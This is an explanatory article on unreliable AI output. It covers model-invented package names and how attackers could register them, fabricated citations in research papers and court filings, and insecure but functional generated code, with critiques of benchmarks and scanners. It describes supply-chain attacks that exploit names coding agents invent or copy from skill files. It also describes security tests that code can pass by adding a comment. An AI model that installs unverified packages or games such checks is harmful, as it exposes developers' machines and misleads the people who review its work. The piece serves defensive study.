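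Churilov concludes that the models of 2026 are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, but the similar percentages are only loosely comparable. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models to list packages, whereas Churilov read them from the code and any installation commands. A model asked for a list may well add doubtful names that it would not have used in a program. Spracklen and colleagues also counted any name missing from the registry as nonexistent, so their figures probably include some of the built-in modules that Djire and colleagues describe. Both differences would make the 2024 models look worse. The requests have also been public since January 2025, and if the newer models saw them in training, their rates are too low.

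Churilov's study is also limited by having a single author, only five models, and one answer per request. The models had no search tool and could not run the installation command. A coding agent that looks packages up may discard most invented names before anyone sees them, and the study can't show how many would remain. It does show that these models continued to invent names when they wrote code without such tools.

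The most useful names for an attacker are the 104 that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. (Earlier versions wrongly gave 127, mostly because 26 of the Python names came only from correct import statements.) The 104 names are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 42% of the 6,363 times a model used an invented name. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160 in model providers' fees.

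Four of the 104 names belong to a section of npm reserved for one organisation, so nobody else can register them. The security firm Socket judged that anyone could register the other 12 npm names. PyPI also blocks some names, but its security staff have not said which of the current 88 PyPI names it would refuse. Over half of the 104 are one character away from a real package, so some would also attract ordinary typosquatters.

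### What happened to the invented names

Churilov checked the registries again in November 2026 and found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, within about six months. One package contained malware, and npm had removed it. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it reserved the name, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so they could be attacks, reservations by researchers or ordinary software.

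The study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that models had not invented. Developers also choose obvious names for legitimate projects, so some of the 25 registrations would probably have happened anyway. The 1% figure is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of names that attackers registered in this period.

Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security staff and to Socket, and the next day accidentally put it in a public repository, where it stayed for six months. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered a larger share of the published names than of the unpublished ones. People registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each.

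Churilov planned the main comparison, between published and unpublished names of similar length and frequency, before looking at the registries. People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The confidence interval excludes an increase in the registration rate of more than 2.5 percentage points, but with so few registrations, the study could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if it reached about 10.5%. The archived copy of the list had just 20 downloads, so it is also unclear whether any attacker saw it. The result is weak evidence that publishing such names is safe, and Churilov no longer prints any that an outsider could register.

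At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed. This shows that a model can keep recommending a name after a registry has identified the package behind it as malicious. The attackers had not necessarily been watching language models, since they could have picked the names for other reasons. npm had put placeholders under 13 of the 23 names, which prevents other attackers from taking them.

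After six months, the registries would still have rejected 99% of the names the models had invented, so a developer who looked up each name would have caught nearly all of them. But that percentage counts every name equally, and an attacker would start by registering the few that models produce most often.

### Demonstrations and attacks

The best-known incident was a harmless experiment by Bar Lanyado. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, he reported in March 2024 that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist. The real tool, from the AI company Hugging Face, is an optional part of a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado published an empty package under the invented name. He also published a dummy package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners, which download everything new on PyPI.

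In three months, the empty package received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered genuine. (The figure on the AI Incident Database's *Bar Lanyado* page is more than 15,000.) He also found instructions to install it in a public repository for Alibaba's research.

The experiment shows that an attacker could have run code on many machines. It is weaker evidence of how many people had followed a language model's suggestion. A person could easily guess the name `huggingface-cli`, and once the command was in a company's instructions, anyone who followed them would have added to the download count. The count can also exceed the number of people because automated systems often reinstall the same packages.

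The second incident involved a name that spread by copying. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering `react-codeshift` on npm on 14 January 2026. Nobody had published a package of that name before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for coding agents to run it. It seems to combine the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

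Eriksen traced it to a single change from October 2025, which added 47 model-written "skills" (text files of instructions for a coding agent) to a repository. Two of them contained the invented command, apparently because nobody had tried it. Other developers then copied the repository, one into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated the instructions into Japanese. The 237 repositories are therefore mostly copies of one mistake, and Eriksen found no major projects among them.

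After Eriksen registered the name, the package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from mirrors and scanners, and then between one and four a day. Unused packages normally get none after the first day, so he attributes the later downloads to agents that were following the skill. This is plausible, though you can't tell from a download count whether an agent ran the command or a person copied it. No one was harmed because the package he published was a safe placeholder.

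In this case, a model had to invent `react-codeshift` only once. The name then became part of the instructions, and an agent could follow them exactly and still run the wrong package. The laboratory studies don't measure this risk. Spracklen and colleagues tested whether a model would invent the same name again.

Attacks are harder to confirm, because confirmation requires both malicious code and evidence of why the attacker chose the name. Durnas describes a malicious npm package whose name is a shortened form of a popular plugin's name. npm has since taken control of it, but it was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. The malware is confirmed, but Durnas says that Aikido, the security firm that published both her article and Eriksen's, can't prove what the attacker intended. The downloads could come from people following a model, from old documentation or from other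 software that depends on the package. The malicious package in Churilov's study is closer to a confirmed case, since the models had invented its name before the attacker registered it, but the attacker's reason is unknown there too. Work from July 2026 called HalluSquatting also concerns attacks that exploit names invented by models.

### Looking the name up

Looking up every name in the registry before installing it adds almost no security, because the installation command already fails harmlessly if the package doesn't exist. If an attacker has registered the name, the package does exist and passes the check. The lookup can still save time, or stop somebody from publishing instructions like those for `react-codeshift`.

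Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call this "the illusion of verification". They add that an attacker can write convincing documentation and create a GitHub page that looks like a real project's, so even a careful developer who checks the package may be misled.

A wrong package can also exist without any attacker. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, which is not the PDF library tabula-py. Suppose a model writes a program using tabula-py that begins with `import tabula`, and Python reports that the module is missing. A developer or an agent might reasonably run `pip install tabula`, which succeeds but installs the wrong package. If that package isn't malicious, the program will probably fail later, when it calls a function the package lacks. An attacker who controlled such a name could copy the real library's functions so that the program would work.

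Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to measure how often this happens. They gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and passed the harder cases to a larger Llama model. About a third of the requests were deliberate traps, such as a request for a package that did not exist. The models named 823 packages, and a two-stage detector flagged 179 of them. Half of those were missing from PyPI. The other half existed, but the detector flagged them as suspicious because of details such as the number of listed maintainers. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check would have caught only half of the inventions.

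That conclusion is too strong. Their detector reads names from import statements as well as installation commands, and it checks whether an import name might belong to a differently named package only when PyPI has no package of that name. Of the 90 flags for packages that exist, 54 were for six names, including `tabula`, that are the correct import names of well-known libraries. Many of the flagged programs may have been right. Churilov had to correct a similar mistake. Raj and Sahu also say that they did not check each flagged package by hand. Their example shows convincingly that an existence check can pass the wrong package, but their figure of one half doesn't show how often this happens.

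Spracklen and colleagues and Churilov both count a package name as real if it is in the registry, even if the package doesn't do what the program needs, so their measurements miss this kind of error.

Checking a package's details is more informative than checking that it exists, but an attacker can prepare for that check too. The number of maintainers listed and whether the package links to a GitHub page provided 82% of the signal in Raj and Sahu's detector. A rule using only those two features did as well as their trained classifier. But anyone can create a GitHub page, and Raj and Sahu did not test packages that an attacker had designed to look respectable. The rule would also flag many new, legitimate packages.

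Asking a model to check whether a package exists has mixed results. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models real and invented package names, and three recognised over 75% of the names they had invented themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified nearly every name as valid. In Raj and Sahu's test, the larger Llama model produced clean code for only 14 of the 85 requests on which the smaller one had failed, and it often invented the same names. A second model is a poor check if it has learned the same mistakes, so Raj and Sahu suggest using one from a different model family.

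It is more effective to check who published the package and whether anyone has decided to trust it. Durnas recommends looking at the publisher and the registration date, and restricting an agent's permission to install packages by itself. Spracklen and colleagues recommend that a person approve every new package, and that projects record a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved version so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. However, a harmful package approved by mistake would still match its fingerprint.

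### Supplying real names

Another approach is to make the model less likely to invent a name. With retrieval, software searches a database of real packages for descriptions that match the request and adds the best matches to the prompt. This is meant to raise *p*, the share of right answers in the earlier formula, without changing the check.

Spracklen and colleagues built such a database from the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and gave the models five suggestions per request. The share of invented names fell from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, and from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama 7B. Limiting the database to popular packages also makes it harder for an attacker to get a new package into the suggestions.

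Djire and colleagues ran a broader test on eight small open models, asking each to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. The table gives the average share of invented names across the eight models.

| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |
| All four | 29.7% | 18.1% |

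Retrieval helped every model in Python and Ruby and all but one in Rust, but it made seven of the eight worse in JavaScript. Gemma 1B's error rate there rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm database or its settings, but they did not find the cause. An organisation that introduces retrieval without measuring the result could therefore end up with more invented names.

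They also tried prompts that already contained a fabricated package name, as a user might write after reading about it somewhere. The rate rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby it reached between 81% and 95%. The two defences that held up best under these prompts were retrieval and having the model review and revise its answer. Models this small are probably easier to mislead than the ones Churilov tested, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models. But the increase is a concern for agents, which take many of their instructions from files written by other people or models.

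### Whether a stricter language helps

Rust has one of the strictest compilers in common use. If that strictness protected against invented packages, Rust programs should contain fewer of them, or the invented packages should at least do less damage.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested the first possibility in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*. They gave 2,794 programming tasks to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and examined 48,494 references to crates (Rust packages). They report that 22.2% of the references were wrong, with rates ranging from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. This appears to be several times the rate that Churilov found in Python and JavaScript.

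The true rate is probably much lower. Zheng and colleagues classified 45% of the wrong references as real modules that the model had mistaken for crates, many of them in Rust's standard library. For example, a program can call `HashMap::new` to create a table of keys and values if an earlier line imports `std::collections::HashMap`. The rules they describe treat `HashMap` in that call as a crate name, so they could count it as an error even when the import is there. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are standard Rust types with a stray letter in front. These look like mistakes by the software that extracted the names, and they account for about one in eight of the reported errors.

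Other results also suggest that the rate may come largely from the method of counting, because it hardly depended on the model's ability or settings. It was nearly the same for a model with half a billion parameters and one with 236 billion, and it barely changed when Zheng and colleagues made the models' choices far more random. In Python, by contrast, more randomness raised the rate sharply.

This could also explain why retrieval changed the rate by less than two percentage points for each of the three models in their test, and slightly raised it for one. Retrieval cut the Rust rate by about 25 points for Djire and colleagues, but they asked for a list of packages, so a model could copy the suggestions. A list of real crates can't do much to prevent errors involving a standard module in the middle of a program, whether the model misused the module or the extraction software misread it.

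Even so, neither study offers evidence that a stricter compiler makes models invent fewer packages. In Djire and colleagues' test, which counts standard modules correctly, Rust had the highest average rate of invented packages among the four languages before retrieval. A likely reason is that models are trained on much less Rust than Python or JavaScript. The compiler's rules don't give a model more information about which crates exist.

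The second possibility is that strictness limits the damage. Zheng and colleagues stress that naming a crate in a Rust program doesn't download it. Somebody must also list it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`, or the program won't compile. That file gives a reviewer one place to look for new dependencies. This safeguard isn't unique to Rust, since an import statement in Python doesn't download anything either. It is also weaker when a coding agent writes both files, because the agent may respond to a missing-crate error by adding the name to the list.

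If an attacker has registered the name, Rust's build tool then downloads the attacker's crate and compiles it. The compiler checks it as strictly as any other code, but malicious code can satisfy every rule about types and memory. A crate can also include a build script, which runs during the build, and macros, which run inside the compiler. Even if the compiler then rejects the developer's program, the attacker's code will already have run.

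## Invented citations, the same error in prose

A reference to a published paper resembles a package name. It has a strict form, with fields for the authors, title, journal and year, and often a DOI, a permanent identifier for the document. Anyone can look it up, but a correctly formed reference can still point to a paper that doesn't exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found an example in a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly a 2023 article by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu and colleagues could not find this article in any major database.

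### How often models invent references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The prompt required JSON with fields for the author, title, venue, year and type. Software then searched bibliographic databases and the web for each title. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Answers in valid JSON | References with no matching paper |
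|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 50.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 62.9% | 94.9% |

Hunyuan did badly on both measures, but for the other four models, valid JSON was almost unrelated to whether the cited papers existed. Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the format but still invented more than a fifth of its references. Across all 13 models, the share of invented references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, probably because the newest papers were published too late to be in the training data.

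Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models without search in four fields. The share of references that software could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, up from 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. The true rates of invented references are somewhat lower, since 8 in a sample of 75 unconfirmed references were real.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counted responses instead of references. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses contained an invented reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time, so roughly a fifth of its answers contained an invented reference.

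A model that can search the web can copy a real reference instead of composing one. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten older search-equipped systems gave when asked research questions. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. By that definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 3.0% of its links and Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" agent invented 13.3%.

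In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked the system about orthopaedic surgery. Search was available, but they did not control whether the system used it. They classified 7.1% of 2,736 references as fabricated, a category that included real papers missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 49.3% of the references were fully correct. The most common mistake was in the PubMed number, the part of a reference that a computer could check most easily.

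These rates are lower than most of those without search, but the studies used different questions and models. Xu and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together. Training models to search may even lead them to invent more references when search is unavailable. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 and 2026 without internet access, and the newer ones cited far more works and gave more fake references per answer. The paper's conjecture is that training with search tools taught the models to cite often, and they keep doing so when they have nothing to cite from.

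Citations can also be too vague to look up. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations mentioned guidelines without enough detail to identify a document. An installation command, by contrast, needs an exact name. The same small study found that all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, were verifiable, so high rates of invention aren't inevitable.

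### Why the rates for code and prose can't be compared

Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's study and 56.8% of the references it gave in Naser's. The second rate is almost 16 times the first, but the two tasks are too different for that ratio to measure how much less reliable the model is in prose. Programs use the same popular packages again and again, and every mention of one counts as a success. Naser asked for lists of papers on particular topics, which gives a model fewer easy successes.

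What a study counts matters just as much within code. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models went along with prompts that named nonexistent packages 94% of the time for npm and 63% for PyPI. Churilov's rates for ordinary requests were below 6%, and lower for JavaScript than for Python. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that citation studies are hard to compare even with each other, because they request references and define hallucination in different ways.

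The evidence doesn't show whether models are more likely to invent a reference than a package. A fair comparison would give the same models matched tasks in code and prose and count the errors the same way. HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark that Rao and colleagues mention, comes closest because it covers both programming and scientific attribution. But it uses separate prompts and checks for each, so its rates also have different denominators.

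### Court filings and published papers

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It mostly includes only cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

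Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible, especially as lawyers' use of AI has been growing. But the latest figures may still rise as courts rule on filings and Charlotin finds the rulings. Subtler errors, which courts are less likely to spot, may not have fallen along with invented cases.

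Invented citations were becoming more common in research papers up to early 2026. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences and confirmed by hand that 604 had at least one reference that was untraceable or seriously wrong. The share of such papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Models can't be responsible for all of these, because some predate ChatGPT. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found invented references in nearly 300 language research papers from 2024 and 2025. Over a hundred of those were in the main or "Findings" collections of a single conference, EMNLP 2025.

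Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. They found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). In total, 4,046 of the 97.1 million verified references were fabricated (Eye on Optics, *Fake citations abound in medical literature*, 2026), or about one in 24,000.

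In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a far higher rate for the same archive, PubMed Central, with about one reference in 370 invented by August 2025. They measured the share of references they could not trace, then subtracted the share from before language models were in wide use. They estimated 146,932 invented references across four collections of papers for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

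The later date explains only part of the gap between the two audits. Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper is especially likely to lack one. The team also did not estimate how many fakes it missed. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole rise in untraceable references to models, although other changes in what people cite could have contributed. The true figure is probably between the two estimates. Both audits found a sharp increase from mid-2024.

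### Who performs the lookup

A strict format protects a reader from an invented reference no better than it protects a developer from an invented package. But the developer has an advantage, because the installer has to look up the name to install the package. The lookup takes the developer no extra effort, and if the name doesn't exist, the command fails before anything runs.

Nobody has to look up a reference to submit, publish or read a paper. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying ready-formatted references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The survey had only 94 usable responses, so these figures are rough, but they are consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found when they followed biology papers from their first online version to a journal. In the journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references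 were still there.

People who check their references can still miss an invented one. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all its references because he knew that models invent them. A journal editor then queried one, and it was fake. Unlike a package installer, which checks each name every time it runs, an author has to remember to recheck the references after every edit.

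Naser's software took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference to query three databases. Interpreting a failed lookup takes longer, because no database lists everything ever published, whereas a registry's list of packages is complete. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references, of which 1,301 turned out to be real papers and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to sort the flagged references.

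Asking models to check references didn't help. With search on, the 13 models judged only 38% of a hundred references correctly, when guessing would have got half right. A score that far below chance suggests something unusual about the test entries or the prompt, so it probably isn't a fair measure of the models' ability, but it gives no reason to rely on them.

A failed installation interrupts the developer, who can fix the problem in minutes, but an invented reference leaves the rest of a paper intact and can stay there for months. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026, more than nine months after publishing it. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references, which an ordinary database query could have done, and most of the references it produced were untraceable. When Topaz's team audited biomedical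 papers, 98.4% of those in which it found fake references had not been corrected or retracted.

Invented citations often harm people other than the lawyer who files them. A New York judge warned that invented cases waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer may still win if the argument is otherwise sound. In one case, the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

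Code is more exposed than prose in one respect, because an attacker who registers an invented package name can run programs on the developer's machine. Writing a paper to match an invented citation gives no such access to a reader's computer. Invented references would also be harder to exploit because they are less predictable. Xu and colleagues found that real references recurred across repeated requests much more often than invented ones. In Naser's study, 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited were real. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a package exists, since all five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names.

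A fake reference can still pass a lookup without any attacker involved. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it can't find the works. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication. So someone who searches for an invented title may find it, along with papers that cite it.

Publishers and software makers can automate the lookup for prose too. According to 李 and 梅, the *Science* journals already check references with automated tools, and their spokesperson said they had not found an invented reference in any published paper. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests each link before the answer is final. Dead links fell from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tool could not classify about a fifth of Claude's links, mostly because of paywalls, slow responses and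 sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links the tool had already rejected.

### Real sources with false descriptions

Even a perfect lookup shows only that a source exists. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam and found that a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented the source. This happened with right answers as well as wrong ones, so a correct answer did not guarantee that its references supported it. Legal research tools that retrieve from databases of real cases still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

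Installing the wrong real package, such as `tabula`, often causes the kind of visible error Willison had in mind, but a false description of a real court case causes no error.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again. Because the cases were real, looking up their names would not have revealed the problem.

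## Code that compiles and works but can be attacked

Suppose a website lets customers upload documents in a ZIP archive, a single file that bundles many others. The archive stores a name for each document, and an importer saves each document under its name in an import folder. A model might write the importer like this in Python:

```python
def import_archive(archive, folder):
    for name in archive.namelist():
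        target = folder / name
        target.write_bytes(archive.read(name))
```

This works for ordinary archives. But whoever made the archive chose the names, and in a file path two dots mean "the folder above". If a name begins with `../`, the importer saves the document outside the import folder, where it may overwrite one of the website's own files. A short check prevents this:

```python
def import_archive(archive, folder):
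    root = folder.resolve()
    for name in archive.namelist():
        target = (root / name).resolve()
        if not target.is_relative_to(root):
            raise ValueError("name leads outside the import folder")
        target.write_bytes(archive.read(name))
```

Here `resolve` works out where a path really leads, and the `if` line stops the import when that place is outside the folder.

Both versions are legal Python with no type errors, and both pass a functional test, which checks whether code does the requested job on ordinary inputs. Telling them apart requires a security test, which runs code on hostile inputs to see whether an attacker could make it do harm. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses an importer like this to explain why functional tests miss security flaws. The flaw is path traversal, number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a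 public catalogue of types of software weakness.

The leap-year function gave the wrong answer for some years. The importer does everything it is supposed to do, but it also does something nobody wanted, so testing its intended behavior can't reveal the problem.

Current models often leave the check out. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave models short tasks that invite path traversal. At least half of the working programs from each of the newest models, except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were insecure. When the task was to unpack an archive, Python programs called a library function that extracts everything without a filter, and C programs copied an example from the prompt that had no check. Most Go programs included a check.

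### Compile rates and security rates

A compiler doesn't check whether a program saves a file in the wrong folder, so insecure code should compile about as easily as secure code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), an early and influential study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on tasks where a security mistake was likely. About 40% of the programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable.

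Tihanyi and colleagues later examined 331,000 C programs written by nine models, using formal verification, which analyses a program mathematically instead of running it on chosen inputs. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, at least 62.07% of the programs were vulnerable, with only minor differences between models. The collection contained only programs that compile, so the compiler had accepted all the vulnerable ones.

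The 62% may include programs that an attacker couldn't exploit. C allows a program to write past the end of its storage, and a formal analysis can count that error even in a program no attacker would ever reach. Toth and colleagues found exploitable flaws in at least 11.16% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4. The share of "vulnerable" code therefore depends heavily on the kind of program and on what the researchers count.

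Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, has repeated the same test since 2025, which makes changes over time easier to follow. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment describing its purpose. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's scanner then searches the code for known flaws without running it.

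Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported flaws in 45% of tasks in the first round, leaving 55% secure. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the secure share at 56%, although the syntax was correct in nearly 100% of cases. According to the spring update, syntax had been correct only about half the time in 2023. This improvement in syntax did almost nothing for security, which the update reported had stayed between 45% and 55% throughout.

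On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average had reached 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the best score at 73%.

### Where the October gain lies

The software developer Jeroen Vonk checked the announcement in a blog post, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), which compares the share of secure code for each type of flaw with the July figure. The table adds Veracode's spring figures.

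| Type of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

SQL injection happens when a program pastes a user's text into a database command and part of that text runs as a command. Cross-site scripting is a similar mistake on a web page, where one visitor's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. Log injection happens when a program copies line breaks from a user's text into its log, which lets an attacker forge entries. Of the four types, only the result for cross-site scripting changed by more than a point, and models still got it wrong in 82% of cases.

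Veracode attributes the split to the reasoning needed to avoid each flaw. To avoid SQL injection or weak cryptography, a model only has to recognise a familiar pattern and use the standard alternative. To avoid cross-site scripting or log injection, it has to follow a user's text through the program and clean it at the right point. Log injection has no ready-made remedy, but Vonk adds that cross-site scripting does, and that modern web frameworks apply it by default, so a model may use it without tracing where the text came from.

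The difficulty of following data can't be the whole explanation, though. Santos de Moura and colleagues also tested log injection, using short functions that receive a message and write it to a log. The data takes almost no effort to follow, and the fix is to remove line breaks from the message. Yet nearly all the working programs were insecure, whichever company made the model. A more likely reason is that a log with unfiltered line breaks works until somebody attacks it, so programmers seldom remove them and models are trained on few examples of code that removes them.

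The rise from 56% to 62% is also less reliable than it looks. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so adding newer, stronger models could explain some of the increase. The two averages may cover different sets of results. Veracode described the 56% as an average over four rounds of testing and more than 100 models, but Vonk found that the 62% matches the average of October's 18 models alone.

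Vonk also couldn't reconcile the 62% with the figures beneath it. October's results average 50.4% across the four types of flaw and 52.9% across the four languages. In the spring design, every type and every language had 20 of the 80 tasks, so both averages should have equalled the overall one. In July, large, medium and small models averaged 53%, 51% and 51%, and no weighting of those gives the reported 56%. Perhaps the breakdowns include older models that the headline leaves out. If so, the table could understate how much the newest models have improved on cross-site scripting. But if the breakdowns are right for the current models, the real gain since July is about one percentage point.

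The record is also doubtful. Veracode announced in October that 73% broke a previous high of 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier (Veracode, 2025). If each model attempted each of the test's 80 tasks once, 72% and 73% could both be 72.5% rounded differently, or 58 secure answers.

Veracode also has a commercial interest here. According to Vonk, Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-priced model with the company's scanner is safer than a top model without a scanner. This is a reason to want independent measurements, but it doesn't explain the stable pattern in the table, and the Bochum tests confirm the part of that pattern about log injection.

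An overall score near one half is a poor guide to how often ordinary code is insecure, because it averages two types of flaw that models usually avoid with two that they usually don't. A different choice of types would have produced a different score.

### What scanners miss

All of Veracode's figures depend on how well its scanner finds flaws. A scanner that reads code without running it looks for patterns of known mistakes, so it misses any mistake that doesn't fit one. It can also raise false alarms, such as flagging a function that writes a user's text to a log even though another part of the program has already removed the line breaks.

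Security scanners can miss most of the weaknesses that people find. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite SecurityEval, a 2022 set of tasks designed to provoke particular weaknesses. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found the intended weakness in 18.46% of the programs Copilot wrote for these tasks, while people who inspected the same code found it in 73.84%.

If all of CodeQL's alarms were correct, it caught a quarter of the flawed programs and accepted the rest, which is a false-pass rate of 75% in the earlier formula. About 26% of all the programs were free of the intended weakness, and that share rose to only 32% among the programs CodeQL accepted, so a clean scan was weak evidence that a program was secure.

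Other scanners do better. The detector in CyberSecEval, a 2023 benchmark from Meta, found 79% of the flaws labelled by hand, which implies a false-pass rate of 21%. Neither figure can be applied to Veracode's scanner, which is a different product that looks for four types of flaw. But they show that the true share of insecure code could be well above the share a scanner reports.

Checks that read a program's text can also be wrong because text can look right without doing anything. Wu and colleagues reviewed an existing collection of security tests and found that many searched the code for a keyword or an error message from the official fix. A program could pass some of them by mentioning the fix in a comment, which the computer ignores. One test accepted a vulnerable web page after a single comment line was added.

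A scanner also can't show that the code does its job. An empty program contains no vulnerabilities, so a model could score 100% for security by writing only empty programs. A good evaluation therefore has to test both function and security on the same program.

### Rebuilding code that once had a flaw

Several newer benchmarks test security by attacking the program while it runs. BaxBench (2025) has 392 tasks, each requiring a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its software successfully attacks about half of the applications that pass their functional tests. SUSVIBES (2025) turns 186 fixes for real vulnerabilities in Python projects into tasks for coding agents, with separate functional and security tests.

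LSCBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, covers more languages and larger pieces of code. It starts from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them publicly recorded flaws in existing projects. Security experts built the other 35 as Java applications, based on flaws they knew from their own companies' code.

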